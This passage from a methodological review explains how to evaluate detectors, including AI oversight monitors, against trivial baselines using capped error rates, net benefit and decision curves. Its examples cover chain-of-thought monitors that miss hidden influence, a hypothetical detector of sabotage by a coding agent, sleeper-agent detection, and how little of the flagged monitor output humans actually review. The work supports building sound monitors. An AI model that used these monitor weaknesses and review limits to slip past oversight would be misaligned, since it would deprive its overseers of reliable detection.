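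Fu and colleagues used both bounds to test whether three training methods made models' reasoning easier to monitor. They multiplied each bound by TNR₁ alone, since TNR₀ varied little. The average score rose in all 27 combinations of training method, model and monitor when they used the upper bound, and in 26 when they used the lower. The lowest average with the lower bound was 0.36, higher than random flagging could reach in large samples, so the monitors were using information in the reasoning.

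The choice of bound mattered more on individual tasks. On one set of logic problems, training raised the upper-bound score by 12 points out of 100 but lowered the lower-bound score by 6. These task scores can also be based on few negatives. Fu and colleagues sampled eight responses per arm, so if the model gives the cued answer to a question six times, only two responses are left for estimating TNR₁.

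### What the combined score hides

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the capped TPR without either TNR. Under that formula, flagging every response scores a perfect 1, and flagging a random share s of responses also does in large samples. The paper's monitors may be far more selective, but readers cannot confirm this from the score alone.

Other papers give enough detail to identify the main error. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether models disclose that their own values biased an answer, reports the raw TPR, s, the capped TPR and both TNRs alongside g-mean². Both TNRs are near 1 for every model, so the differences between models come from missed influence, not false alarms. Lewis-Lim and colleagues find that g-mean² on the medical questions fell from 0.87 to 0.62 after training drastically shortened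 one model's reasoning. They read the responses and found that the reasoning increasingly presented the cue as agreeing with a clinical argument instead of as the reason for the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) compares passing remarks that sway a model with direct instructions to act on the same detail and hide it. For passing remarks, g-mean² was 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 in four kinds of task. TNR₀ was at least 97%, so frequent false alarms in the control arm do not explain the low scores. Direct instructions raised the monitor's detection rate by 41 to 46 percentage points in the first and third tasks, and g-mean² rose by about a third of its range in both. In the second task, the detection rate rose by 11 percentage points but g-mean² rose by only 0.01. This could be due to more false alarms in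 the intervention arm or to the division by s and the cap, and the combined score does not show which.

Even the plain product has this limitation. The real detector in the 1,000-item example scores 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594. A detector with a TPR of 99% and a TNR of 60% has the same score, but raises 360 false alarms instead of nine and misses one positive instead of 40. A university checking essays for AI writing would want the first detector, and a hospital choosing which patients to test again might want the second. Both would need to see the TPR and FPR to choose, because the scores are identical.

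## When flagging everything is the right decision

The always-flag detector has no information about which items are positive, but acting on every item can still be sensible. Urologists generally recommend a biopsy, without further testing, for men whose blood test shows a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), although only a small proportion of these men have the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. If a miss is harmful enough and the burden of follow-up is small enough, examining everyone does more good than relying on a detector that misses some positives.

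Whether flagging everything is the right decision depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which TPR and FPR do not measure. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that accounts for this difference, and medical researchers now widely use the method to evaluate tests and prediction models.

### Net benefit

The method starts from the threshold probability t, the lowest probability of being positive at which the user would act on an item. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, so t is 10%.

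At a probability of exactly t, the user has no preference between acting and not acting. If acting on a positive brings a benefit B and acting on a negative does harm H, then tB = (1 − t)H, and so H/B = t/(1 − t). For the doctor, one unnecessary biopsy costs a ninth of what finding one cancer is worth. Net benefit counts the hits and subtracts the false alarms at this rate:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

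Here n is the number of items. A decision curve plots net benefit against t, alongside two reference policies, "treat all" and "treat none", which correspond to always-flag and never-flag. Treat-none has no hits and no false alarms, so its net benefit is zero. Treat-all has TP/n = p and FP/n = 1 − p, which gives:

net benefit of treat-all = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The net benefit of treating everyone is zero when p/(1 − p) = t/(1 − t), which means t = p. Treating everyone therefore beats treating no one only if t is below the prevalence. Random flagging at rate r has r times the net benefit of treating everyone, so it falls between these two policies.

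### The worked example at two thresholds

The table uses the earlier test set of 100 positives and 900 negatives. It includes the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 36%, which had the same balanced accuracy as the original detector. Net benefit is per 1,000 items, so a value of 60 is equivalent to 60 hits with no false alarms.

| Policy | Hits | False alarms | Net benefit, t = 2% | Net benefit, t = 20% |
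|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat all | 100 | 900 | 81.6 | −125.0 |
| Detector at 1% FPR | 60 | 9 | 59.8 | 57.8 |
| Detector at 36% FPR | 95 | 324 | 88.4 | 14.0 |

At t = 20%, a hit is worth four false alarms, and the detector at 1% FPR easily beats both reference policies. At t = 2%, a hit is worth 49 false alarms, so treat-all beats this detector because its 40 extra hits outweigh its 891 extra false alarms.

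Treat-all differs from the detector only in also acting on the 931 items that the detector leaves unflagged. Of these, 40 (4.3%) are positive, so acting on them is worthwhile if t is below 4.3%, and the two policies tie at that value. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives the general rule. A detector beats treat-all when the share of positives among unflagged items is below t, and beats treat-none when the share among flagged items, its precision, is above t. The detector at 1% FPR is therefore better than both for any t between 4.3% and 87%.

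Treat-all has the higher net benefit at t = 2% because the 1% cap is too strict for this user, not because the test was faulty or the detector has no information. The last row of the table shows that a detector with many more false alarms would be better than treat-all. If both detector rows came from one detector at different thresholds, the user should lower the threshold instead of abandoning the detector.

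*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) shows how far to lower it. The best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals (1 − p)/p × t/(1 − t). In this example, an extra percentage point of FPR must add at least 2.25 points of TPR at t = 20%, but only 0.18 points at t = 2%.

The two detectors tie at t = 10%, which is also the prevalence. When t = p, net benefit reduces to p × (TPR − FPR), so ranking detectors by Youden's J amounts to assuming that t equals the prevalence.

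### Cases where checking everything wins

In *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), Vickers, Cronin and colleagues applied the method to 740 men whose doctors had recommended a biopsy because of raised PSA. About a quarter had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone only when t was about 10% or higher. The researchers estimated that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, so the model would help nearly all of them, but a man who wanted a biopsy at a 5% risk would do better to have one without using the model.

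Treat-all can also have a higher net benefit than a model because the model's probabilities are wrong. The 2019 guide cites a prostate model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated their risk of cancer. Dividing all of a model's predicted probabilities by ten would leave its AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might decline a biopsy he needed.

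The same choice arises when one AI system checks another's work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer the share of drafts that contained errors and the time that checks and missed errors would take. Across 540 sessions, the reviewer almost always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. When 5% of drafts contained an error, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30. The reviewer checked every line in 54% of those cases.

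A partial check would have been slightly better than checking everything or checking nothing. Looking up one line caught 32% of faulty drafts and, by an exploratory estimate, would have saved about four minutes per draft at the 5% error rate. Even when checking everything is better than checking nothing, a quicker partial check may be better than both.

### When positives are rare

Low prevalence makes treat-all harder to justify and can also make a good detector worse than none. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, consider a conference that screens 20,000 submitted papers for prohibited use of AI, using a hypothetical detector with a TPR of 80%.

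| Share of authors breaking the rule | FPR | Rule-breakers flagged | Compliant authors flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| 1% | 5% | 160 | 990 | 14% |

The first two rows use the same detector at the same threshold, and its precision falls as prevalence falls, as in the earlier screening example. At a violation rate of 1%, most of the accused authors are innocent. The TPR in the last row is still 80%, although a looser threshold would normally raise it. Even if the detector caught all 200 rule-breakers, only 17% of its flags would be correct.

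Whether the detector is worth using depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a wrong accusation is as bad as a missed violation, so t = 50%. The detector at 1% FPR then has a net benefit of 610 hits when 5% of authors break the rule, but −38 when 1% do, which is worse than having no detector. If a flag leads only to a request for clarification, t might be 10%, and the net benefit at the 1% violation rate is 138. For automatic rejection, t might be 90%, and the detector would do more harm than good at either violation rate. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend a series of responses, from a request for clarification to a sanction, each requiring stronger evidence than the last.

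### Policy caps

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also want conferences to state, before they see any cases, the false-accusation rate they will tolerate, while they can still choose it honestly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call such a limit a policy cap. It works like the FPR caps described earlier, but the institution using the detector sets it. The cap means the same thing for every detector, while a score of 0.7 may mean different things in different companies' products.

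Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from four language models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Detector | Measured FPR under the 0.5% cap | AI text missed under the 0.5% cap | AI text missed under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.50% | 0.10–0.35% | 0.05–0.30% |
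| OriginalityAI | 0.55% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 0.50% | 99.65–99.85% | 99.45–99.75% |

Pangram was the only detector to catch nearly all the AI text while meeting the 0.5% cap on false positives. RoBERTa, an older detector trained on text from GPT-2, did worse than random flagging, which would miss 99.5% of the AI text under the 0.5% cap and 99% under the 1% cap.

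GPTZero's result changes completely between the two caps because it wrongly flagged about 14 human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A 0.5% cap allows at most nine false alarms, so the detector could meet it only by flagging nothing. With 14 false alarms in 1,992 passages, its true FPR could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.2%, so the test can't show whether GPTZero would meet a 0.5% cap on new text. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but a single false alarm in this sample gives an FPR of 0.05%.

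A policy cap controls the share of innocent people an institution accuses, not the share of accusations that are wrong. To make at least a share t of its accusations correct, an institution needs:

FPR ≤ TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t

If the TPR is 80% and 90% of flags must be correct, the highest acceptable FPR is 0.47% when 5% of authors break the rule and 0.09% when 1% do. Capping the FPR at 0.5% would be slightly too loose in the first case and far too loose in the second.

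### When reviewers can check only so many items

Net benefit assumes that someone can act on every flag. If reviewers have time for only K of n items, the flag rate has to satisfy:

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR ≤ K/n

Suppose the conference can investigate 300 papers. If 1% of authors break the rule, the detector's 160 correct flags leave room for 140 false ones, so the FPR can be at most 0.7%. If 5% break it, the 800 correct flags at the same TPR exceed the limit even if the FPR is zero.

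Limited review capacity can also make treat-all the worse choice. In the 1,000-item example, treat-all was better than the detector at 1% FPR when t was 2%. But if reviewers can examine only 30 items, 30 chosen at random from all 1,000 would include three positives on average, while 30 chosen at random from the detector's 69 flags would include about 26. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) calculates the net benefit that remains under such limits, and shows in a hypothetical intensive-care unit that a limit on beds changes the best way to allocate them.

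Human review of AI systems already faces a severe capacity limit. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a 1% cap on the FPR would allow up to a million false flags a week. At the current rate of review, people could read every flagged transcript only if the monitors flagged about one in every one to two million. AI agents often review flagged cases first, so the effectiveness of human review depends heavily on how well the agents choose which cases people see.

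When the number of reviews is fixed, the order of the items matters more than the threshold, as in the earlier comparison of agents at a fixed number of reports. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) formalises this by selecting the M answers with the worst scores and breaking ties at random. Any rescaling that preserves the order selects the same answers, so the scores need not be accurate probabilities.

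A detector that gives only yes-or-no flags doesn't show which flags to check first. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments under a US food-assistance programme, where staff may not have time to check every flag. The simulated reviewers start with the type of error that has historically cost the most and check the flags for that type in random order.

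### Objections to net benefit

The main practical difficulty is agreeing on the threshold t. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works out a threshold for ovarian cancer surgery. It uses rough rates of death and severe illness to set the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5 and the benefit of treating a real cancer at 80. This gives t = 5/(5 + 80), or 6%. A more cautious person might choose 1%. Reliable cost data are rare, and costs differ between health systems. Expert bodies also disagree. In 2013, two US heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from a US government-backed panel raised it.

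Vickers and his co-authors reply in the 2019 guide that nobody can use a model to make decisions without some threshold, even if they avoid net benefit. Users also only need to agree on a plausible range of thresholds. In the 1,000-item example, people who choose 10% and 40% would both prefer the detector at 1% FPR to the reference policies, but people who choose 1% and 6% would disagree about whether to treat everyone. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging over the relevant range, such as 5% to 20%, but an average can hide that treat-all is better at one end of it.

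Net benefit is also hard to compare across test sets, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. Its maximum is the prevalence, so a perfect detector scores 0.10 on a set with 10% prevalence and 0.50 on a set with 50%. Rousson and Zumbrunn object that the formula counts only people who receive treatment, and propose adding the benefit to those who correctly avoid it. Their version makes some differences between models easier to see, but ranks the models in the same order at any given t.

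The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight, though later ones may do more harm. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, false positives delay treatment for people who need it. The total doesn't show who is harmed either. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that wrong accusations of AI use fall disproportionately on non-native English speakers.

Finally, net benefit can make a useless model look useful if researchers build and test it on the same data. The 2008 paper gives an example with 500 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. A model built from 20 columns of random numbers typically has an AUC of about 0.70 on these patients, although its true AUC is 0.50. Such a model could appear to beat both treat-all and treat-none on a decision curve, so the comparison needs new patients or a correction for overfitting.

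## How to report a detector against trivial baselines

Readers can find most of the faults described so far if the evaluator publishes the right counts and adds a few rows to the results table, but many evaluators do neither. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, including inadequate baselines and thresholds tuned on the test data, and found at least three in every paper. *SoK* (Rieder, Raschke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of software that detects web trackers and found that they rarely defined a baseline. The main exception was block lists, but many of the studies also used these lists to label their data, and a list will agree with labels it supplied however bad it is.

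### The steps in order

An evaluator can make a capped detection rate checkable in eight steps:

1. State what population the detector will screen and what share of it is likely to be positive.
2. Describe the negatives and where they came from, including how they differ from the positives in topic, date, source, length and style.
3. Set the threshold on separate negatives before scoring the test set, and say whether the detector flags scores equal to the threshold.
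4. Count the false alarms on the test negatives and report the resulting FPR, both overall and for each type of negative.
5. Give the TPR and FPR with 95% intervals and the counts behind them, using the same unit for hits and false alarms.
6. State how many runs, prompts, thresholds and metric settings the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose among them.
7. Run the trivial baselines through the same code as the detector.
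8. Calculate the precision at the prevalence expected in use.

A carefully set threshold can still exceed its target false alarm rate on new data, so false alarms should be recounted on the test set. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents encounter malicious instructions while using tools. Gao set each threshold on 100 separate negative cases and flagged only scores strictly above it. For a 10% cap on false alarms, this gave 95% confidence that no more than 8.9% of similar negatives would exceed the threshold. However, one probe flagged 14 of the 75 test negatives (18.7%). Sampling chance alone would produce a rate this high less than once in 500 times, so the test cases almost certainly differed from those used to set the threshold.

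An overall FPR also may not show where the false alarms fall. One of Gao's monitors, which used only information visible to an outside observer, had an FPR of 2.7% under a 5% cap. Both of its false alarms were among the 14 negatives from tasks set in the messaging program Slack. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent negatives for setting thresholds, too few to guarantee a cap of 5% or even 10%. The monitors never raised an alarm on that benchmark, and Gao left the results blank instead of reporting an FPR of 0%.

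### What medical journals ask for

Medical researchers have had a similar checklist since 2003, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated it to 30 items, several of which match the steps above. Researchers should say how they found their participants, which cut-offs they chose in advance, how they decided on the sample size and what other illnesses the negatives had. They should also give intervals and a table of test results against true diagnoses. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a study whose negatives are all healthy may not show how a test performs in a clinic, where most negatives have something else wrong with them.

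Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people and added or modified 18 items in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. One new item covers whether the condition is distributed in the dataset as expected among the people the test is meant for. Readers could tell from this if a test set was made mostly of positives.

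Many medical papers still leave out checklist items. Studies published after the 2003 checklist reported only 1.4 more items on average than earlier ones. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* found a median of 18.5 out of 29 items in 66 studies, and reporting clearly improved once the checklist was mandatory. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found an average of 19.7 out of 30 items in 74 ultrasound studies, only five of which mentioned following STARD. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* found that 106 studies adequately reported an average of 11.5 out of 34 items. The reviews counted items differently, so these figures do not show which field reports best.

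The most useful item for checking baselines is the table of test results against true diagnoses. A reader can use its four counts to calculate the TPR, FPR, precision and every always-flag score. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found this table in only 9.5% of the studies it examined from the journal *European Radiology* in 2015, and in 19.4% of those from 2019. Longer checklists may not help, since *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. The evidence favours a short list that journals enforce.

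Neither STARD nor its AI version calls for a trivial baseline. Reporting sensitivity and specificity together is enough to reveal a test that flags everyone, but not one that succeeds by detecting something other than the illness.

### The baseline rows

Seven extra rows cover the faults described in earlier sections. The evaluator should run each one through the code that scores the detector, because several of the faults are in that code.

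| Row | Result on a sound test | What a different result, or a win over the detector, suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Always-flag | TPR and FPR both 100%, so over the cap | The test has no negatives, or the metric favours heavy flagging |
| Never-flag | TPR and FPR both 0% | The metric favours silence, as accuracy does when positives are rare |
| Random-flag at the detector's own flag rate | TPR equals FPR | Hits and false alarms have different units, or one lucky flag counts for a whole event |
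| Constant score | No flags, or a TPR equal to the cap with interpolation | The code mishandles tied scores |
| Word-count or metadata classifier | TPR close to FPR | Positives and negatives differ in wording, date, length or source |
| Detector built on shuffled labels | TPR close to FPR | Test answers influenced the training or the choice of settings |
| Detector on a control without the signal | TPR close to FPR | The detector responds to something other than the property |

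The random-flag row uses the detector's own flag rate because a detector may flag far more than its cap allows. On VendorBench-100, for example, random flagging at GLM-5.2's flag rate would have caught slightly more of the fakes than GLM-5.2 did.

For the shuffled-label row, the evaluator shuffles the labels and repeats every step, including training, choosing a prompt and setting the threshold. If the researchers picked the best of 20 prompts on the test set, the best of 20 on shuffled labels will also score above chance, and the margin above chance estimates how much selection inflated the result.

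Sadhu and colleagues ran a related check on their compliance probe, which scores a text by projecting a model's activations onto one direction. They put 200 random directions through the same search for the best settings. The random directions had an AUROC of 0.714, which is a fairer baseline than 0.5 for the probe's 0.952.

The right control depends on the detector. For membership inference, it is a model that was never trained on the data, such as the blind model in the audit of tabular models. For a vulnerability detector, it is the patched version of each function. A lie detector needs honest answers from the same scenario, and a compliance detector needs the same cases with the rule deleted.

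### An invented example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to read transcripts of an AI coding agent's work and rate each one from 1 to 10 for sabotage. The company sets a threshold at the 99th percentile of the ratings on 2,000 separate harmless transcripts, then flags every test transcript rated at or above it. It reports a TPR of 92% "at 1% FPR". All the figures here are invented.

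| Row | Positives flagged (of 200) | Negatives flagged (of 2,000) | TPR | Actual FPR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 184 | 60 | 92% | 3.0% | |
| Always-flag | 200 | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | As expected |
| Never-flag | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | As expected |
| Random-flag at 11.1% | 22 | 222 | 11% | 11.1% | As expected |
| Constant score | 200 | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | Fails: the code reports 100% "at 1% FPR" |
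| Word-count classifier | 3 | 22 | 1.5% | 1.1% | As expected |
| Detector built on shuffled labels | 5 | 54 | 2.5% | 2.7% | As expected |
| Detector with the sabotage removed | 108 | 60 | 54% | 3.0% | Fails: far above the FPR |

The constant-score row reveals an error in the code. The 99th percentile of the harmless ratings is 10, the top of the scale, so the detector flags every transcript rated 10, including 3% of the harmless transcripts in the test. Flagging only ratings above the threshold would fix the error, but the detector would then flag nothing. The company needs finer scores, such as the probability-weighted average rating described earlier, to set a threshold that gives an FPR much closer to 1%.

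The last row reveals a fault in the data. For this control, the company replaced the sabotage in each positive transcript with an honest edit and changed nothing else. The detector still flagged 108 of the 200. Suppose staff read those transcripts and notice that the agent ran its tests before editing the code in the sabotaged runs and after editing it in the harmless ones. In that case, the detector had learned the order of the steps. The word-count classifier missed this difference because it ignores order, so a good result on the word-count row does not prove that positives and negatives match.

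The detector has some ability to recognise sabotage. It flagged 184 transcripts with the sabotage and 108 without it, so removing the sabotage changed its verdict from flag to pass in at least 76 cases.

The company can repair the test by using the edited transcripts as matched negatives, but it needs a separate batch of them to set the threshold. Suppose the detector, now with finer scores, flags 62 of the 200 sabotaged transcripts and two of the 200 edited ones. Its TPR is 31% (95% interval 25% to 38%) and its FPR is 1% (95% interval 0.1% to 3.6%). The company should then rerun every baseline, because the repair could introduce a new difference, such as honest edits that are shorter than the sabotage.

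The company also has to report the precision. In the original test, 184 of 244 flags were correct, or 75%. If only one transcript in 1,000 contains sabotage when the detector is in use, a TPR of 92% and an FPR of 1% would give a precision of 8%. At the actual FPR of 3%, the precision would be 3%.

### Which detection rate to report

*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks researchers who build detectors of misaligned AI to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. The post responds to an Anthropic article on detecting "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when they see a hidden trigger. The article's detectors had AUROCs of about 97% to 99%, which left little room to show that a new detector was better. One reply gave the article's main results in the proposed form.

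FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of the plot's width on a linear axis, but half of it on a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%. Random flagging stays on the diagonal, so readers can still see the no-skill line.

Gao's results show that AUROC can be a poor guide to how a detector performs under a cap on its false positive rate (FPR). One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual agent runs but caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold for a 5% FPR cap. In an exploratory test on another dataset, Gao trained a probe to do well at FPRs of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its true positive rate under a 10% cap rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Someone choosing a probe by AUROC would have picked the one that did worse under that cap.

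Reporting several caps is also informative. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests combinations of a guard model, which screens for harmful content, with two measures of how unusual a text is. A different combination had the highest average recall at each cap:

| Detector | Recall at 0.5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
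| Guard model | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Guard + both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

The differences are small at the 0.5% cap, but at the 2% cap the best combination is ahead by six percentage points. A researcher who reported only one cap could choose the one that made their preferred detector look better.

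Rieder and colleagues recommend scores that do not depend on a threshold, because a result at one threshold describes performance only at that threshold. Such scores catch a problem that capped rates can miss. The replicated deception probe, for example, ranked lies fairly well even though its threshold was badly placed. Reporting the AUROC next to the capped rates takes almost no extra work and lets readers tell a weak signal from a bad threshold.

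*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends choosing the metric based on the decision instead. It suggests net benefit when the user knows the right threshold, and precision or recall among the top K items when reviewers can check exactly K. AUROC suits ranking tasks where K is uncertain. This advice is better for someone choosing a detector for one job, but fixed caps are more practical for comparing detectors across papers, because researchers rarely know how much each kind of error would harm every future user.

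### How strong a baseline must be

A detector can beat every row in the table and still be no better than a cheap alternative. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, propose a score for how much of a new method's advantage a simpler method can match:

simple baseline strength = (M_simple − M_trivial) / (M_new − M_trivial)

Each M is a score on the same metric. The trivial predictor gives a constant answer or applies a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. A strength of 0 means the simple method is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the new method.

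Ellington and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers that had each introduced a deep-learning method in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. Claude's code was limited to 30 minutes of running time and could not use a graphics processor or pretrained models. The baselines had a median strength of 95.5%, and on 12 tasks they equalled or beat the published method. On six tasks their strength was below 50%, which means the published methods had a large advantage there.

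The formula also works for detectors. On Sadhu and colleagues' compliance data, the best trivial baselines averaged an AUROC of 0.925 and the probe averaged 0.952. With 0.5 as the trivial score, the strength is 0.425 / 0.452, or 94%. On WikiMIA, where the trivial score is a TPR of 5%, the blind word-count classifier reached 94.7% and the best attack 43.2%, so the strength is 89.7 / 38.2, or 235%.

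Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of trivial predictor. In the 1,000-item example, the real detector was 95.1% accurate. A simple method with 92% accuracy would have a strength of 93% measured from a coin flip, which is 50% accurate, but only 39% measured from never flagging, which is 90% accurate. The best uninformed detector, which the Dutch Draw identifies, is the more demanding and more sensible choice.

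Researchers disagree about what counts as a fair baseline. Arp and colleagues recommend simple, well-understood models, along with automated model-building tools to set a minimum standard. Ellington and colleagues define simplicity mainly by limits on computing, so 85 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used a neural-network library. Claude's instructions also often stated the published score it had to match.

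Gao instead gives the baseline the same visible information as the probe, at the same moment. On one dataset, where the baseline used only features of the wording, adding activations raised the TPR from 38% to 64% under a 5% cap. On a second, where the baseline also used predictions from a larger language model, the TPR rose from 61% to 72%. On AgentDojo, with a similarly strong baseline, adding activations produced no gain. The tasks differ, so these results do not isolate the effect of the baseline, but they show why a claimed gain means little without a description of the baseline.

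Omitting one baseline can change a conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues' probe passed in 11 areas, one short of its target of 12. An earlier calculation had counted 13 passes, but it accidentally left out the sentiment baseline, and one of those passes depended on a rounding error.

Adding baselines can also make the standard unfairly high. Sadhu and colleagues compared the probe with whichever of seven baselines scored highest in each area, and some areas had as few as 16 test pairs. When scores are this noisy, the highest of seven tends to be inflated by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the strongest baseline on validation data and scoring only that one on the test set.

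How strong the baselines need to be depends on the claim. To argue that a test is sound, an evaluator needs the uninformed rows, the blind classifier and the control. To argue that people should use a new detector, the evaluator also needs the best simple alternative. A simple alternative can win even when the test is sound. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and a valid signal for another. A word-count classifier that finds policy violations may be good enough for sorting a review queue, even though it cannot show that a rival detector understands the policy.

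### The cost of enough negatives

Meeting the strictest cap in *PSA* requires many independent negatives. A threshold with a 95% guarantee needs at least 299 for a 1% cap, 2,995 for a 0.1% cap, and nearly 300,000 for the 0.001% cap that some privacy researchers use.

Repeated measurements do not reduce these numbers. Gao's AgentDojo test contained 602 scored agent runs but only 82 separate cases, because the agent attempted each case up to ten times.

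Using only the minimum number of negatives also forces a very strict threshold. With 299 negatives, the threshold must be at the highest negative score, and the expected FPR is 1/300, or 0.33%. With 3,000 negatives, 20 can score above the threshold under the same guarantee for a 1% cap, and the expected FPR is 0.7%. The extra negatives allow a lower threshold with an expected FPR closer to the cap, which usually raises the TPR.

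Ordinary negatives are often easy to collect, because when positives are rare, almost every transcript in a company's records is a negative. The evaluator only has to read the transcripts the detector flags, which is about 30 out of 3,000 at an FPR near 1%. Reading them is essential at very low FPR caps. If one transcript in 1,000 is positive, the 3,000 will include about three positives, and mistaking those for false alarms would use up the whole allowance under a 0.1% cap.

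Matched negatives take much more work than ordinary ones because someone usually has to make them. If each honest edit in the invented example took ten minutes, 299 would take about 50 hours and 2,995 about 500. An evaluator with a limited budget can use thousands of ordinary negatives to measure the FPR at a low cap, and a few hundred matched ones to check whether the FPR rises sharply on harder cases. If the matched negatives are too few to support a 1% cap, the evaluator can report a 5% cap for them, which needs only 59, or give the counts and leave the capped rate blank.
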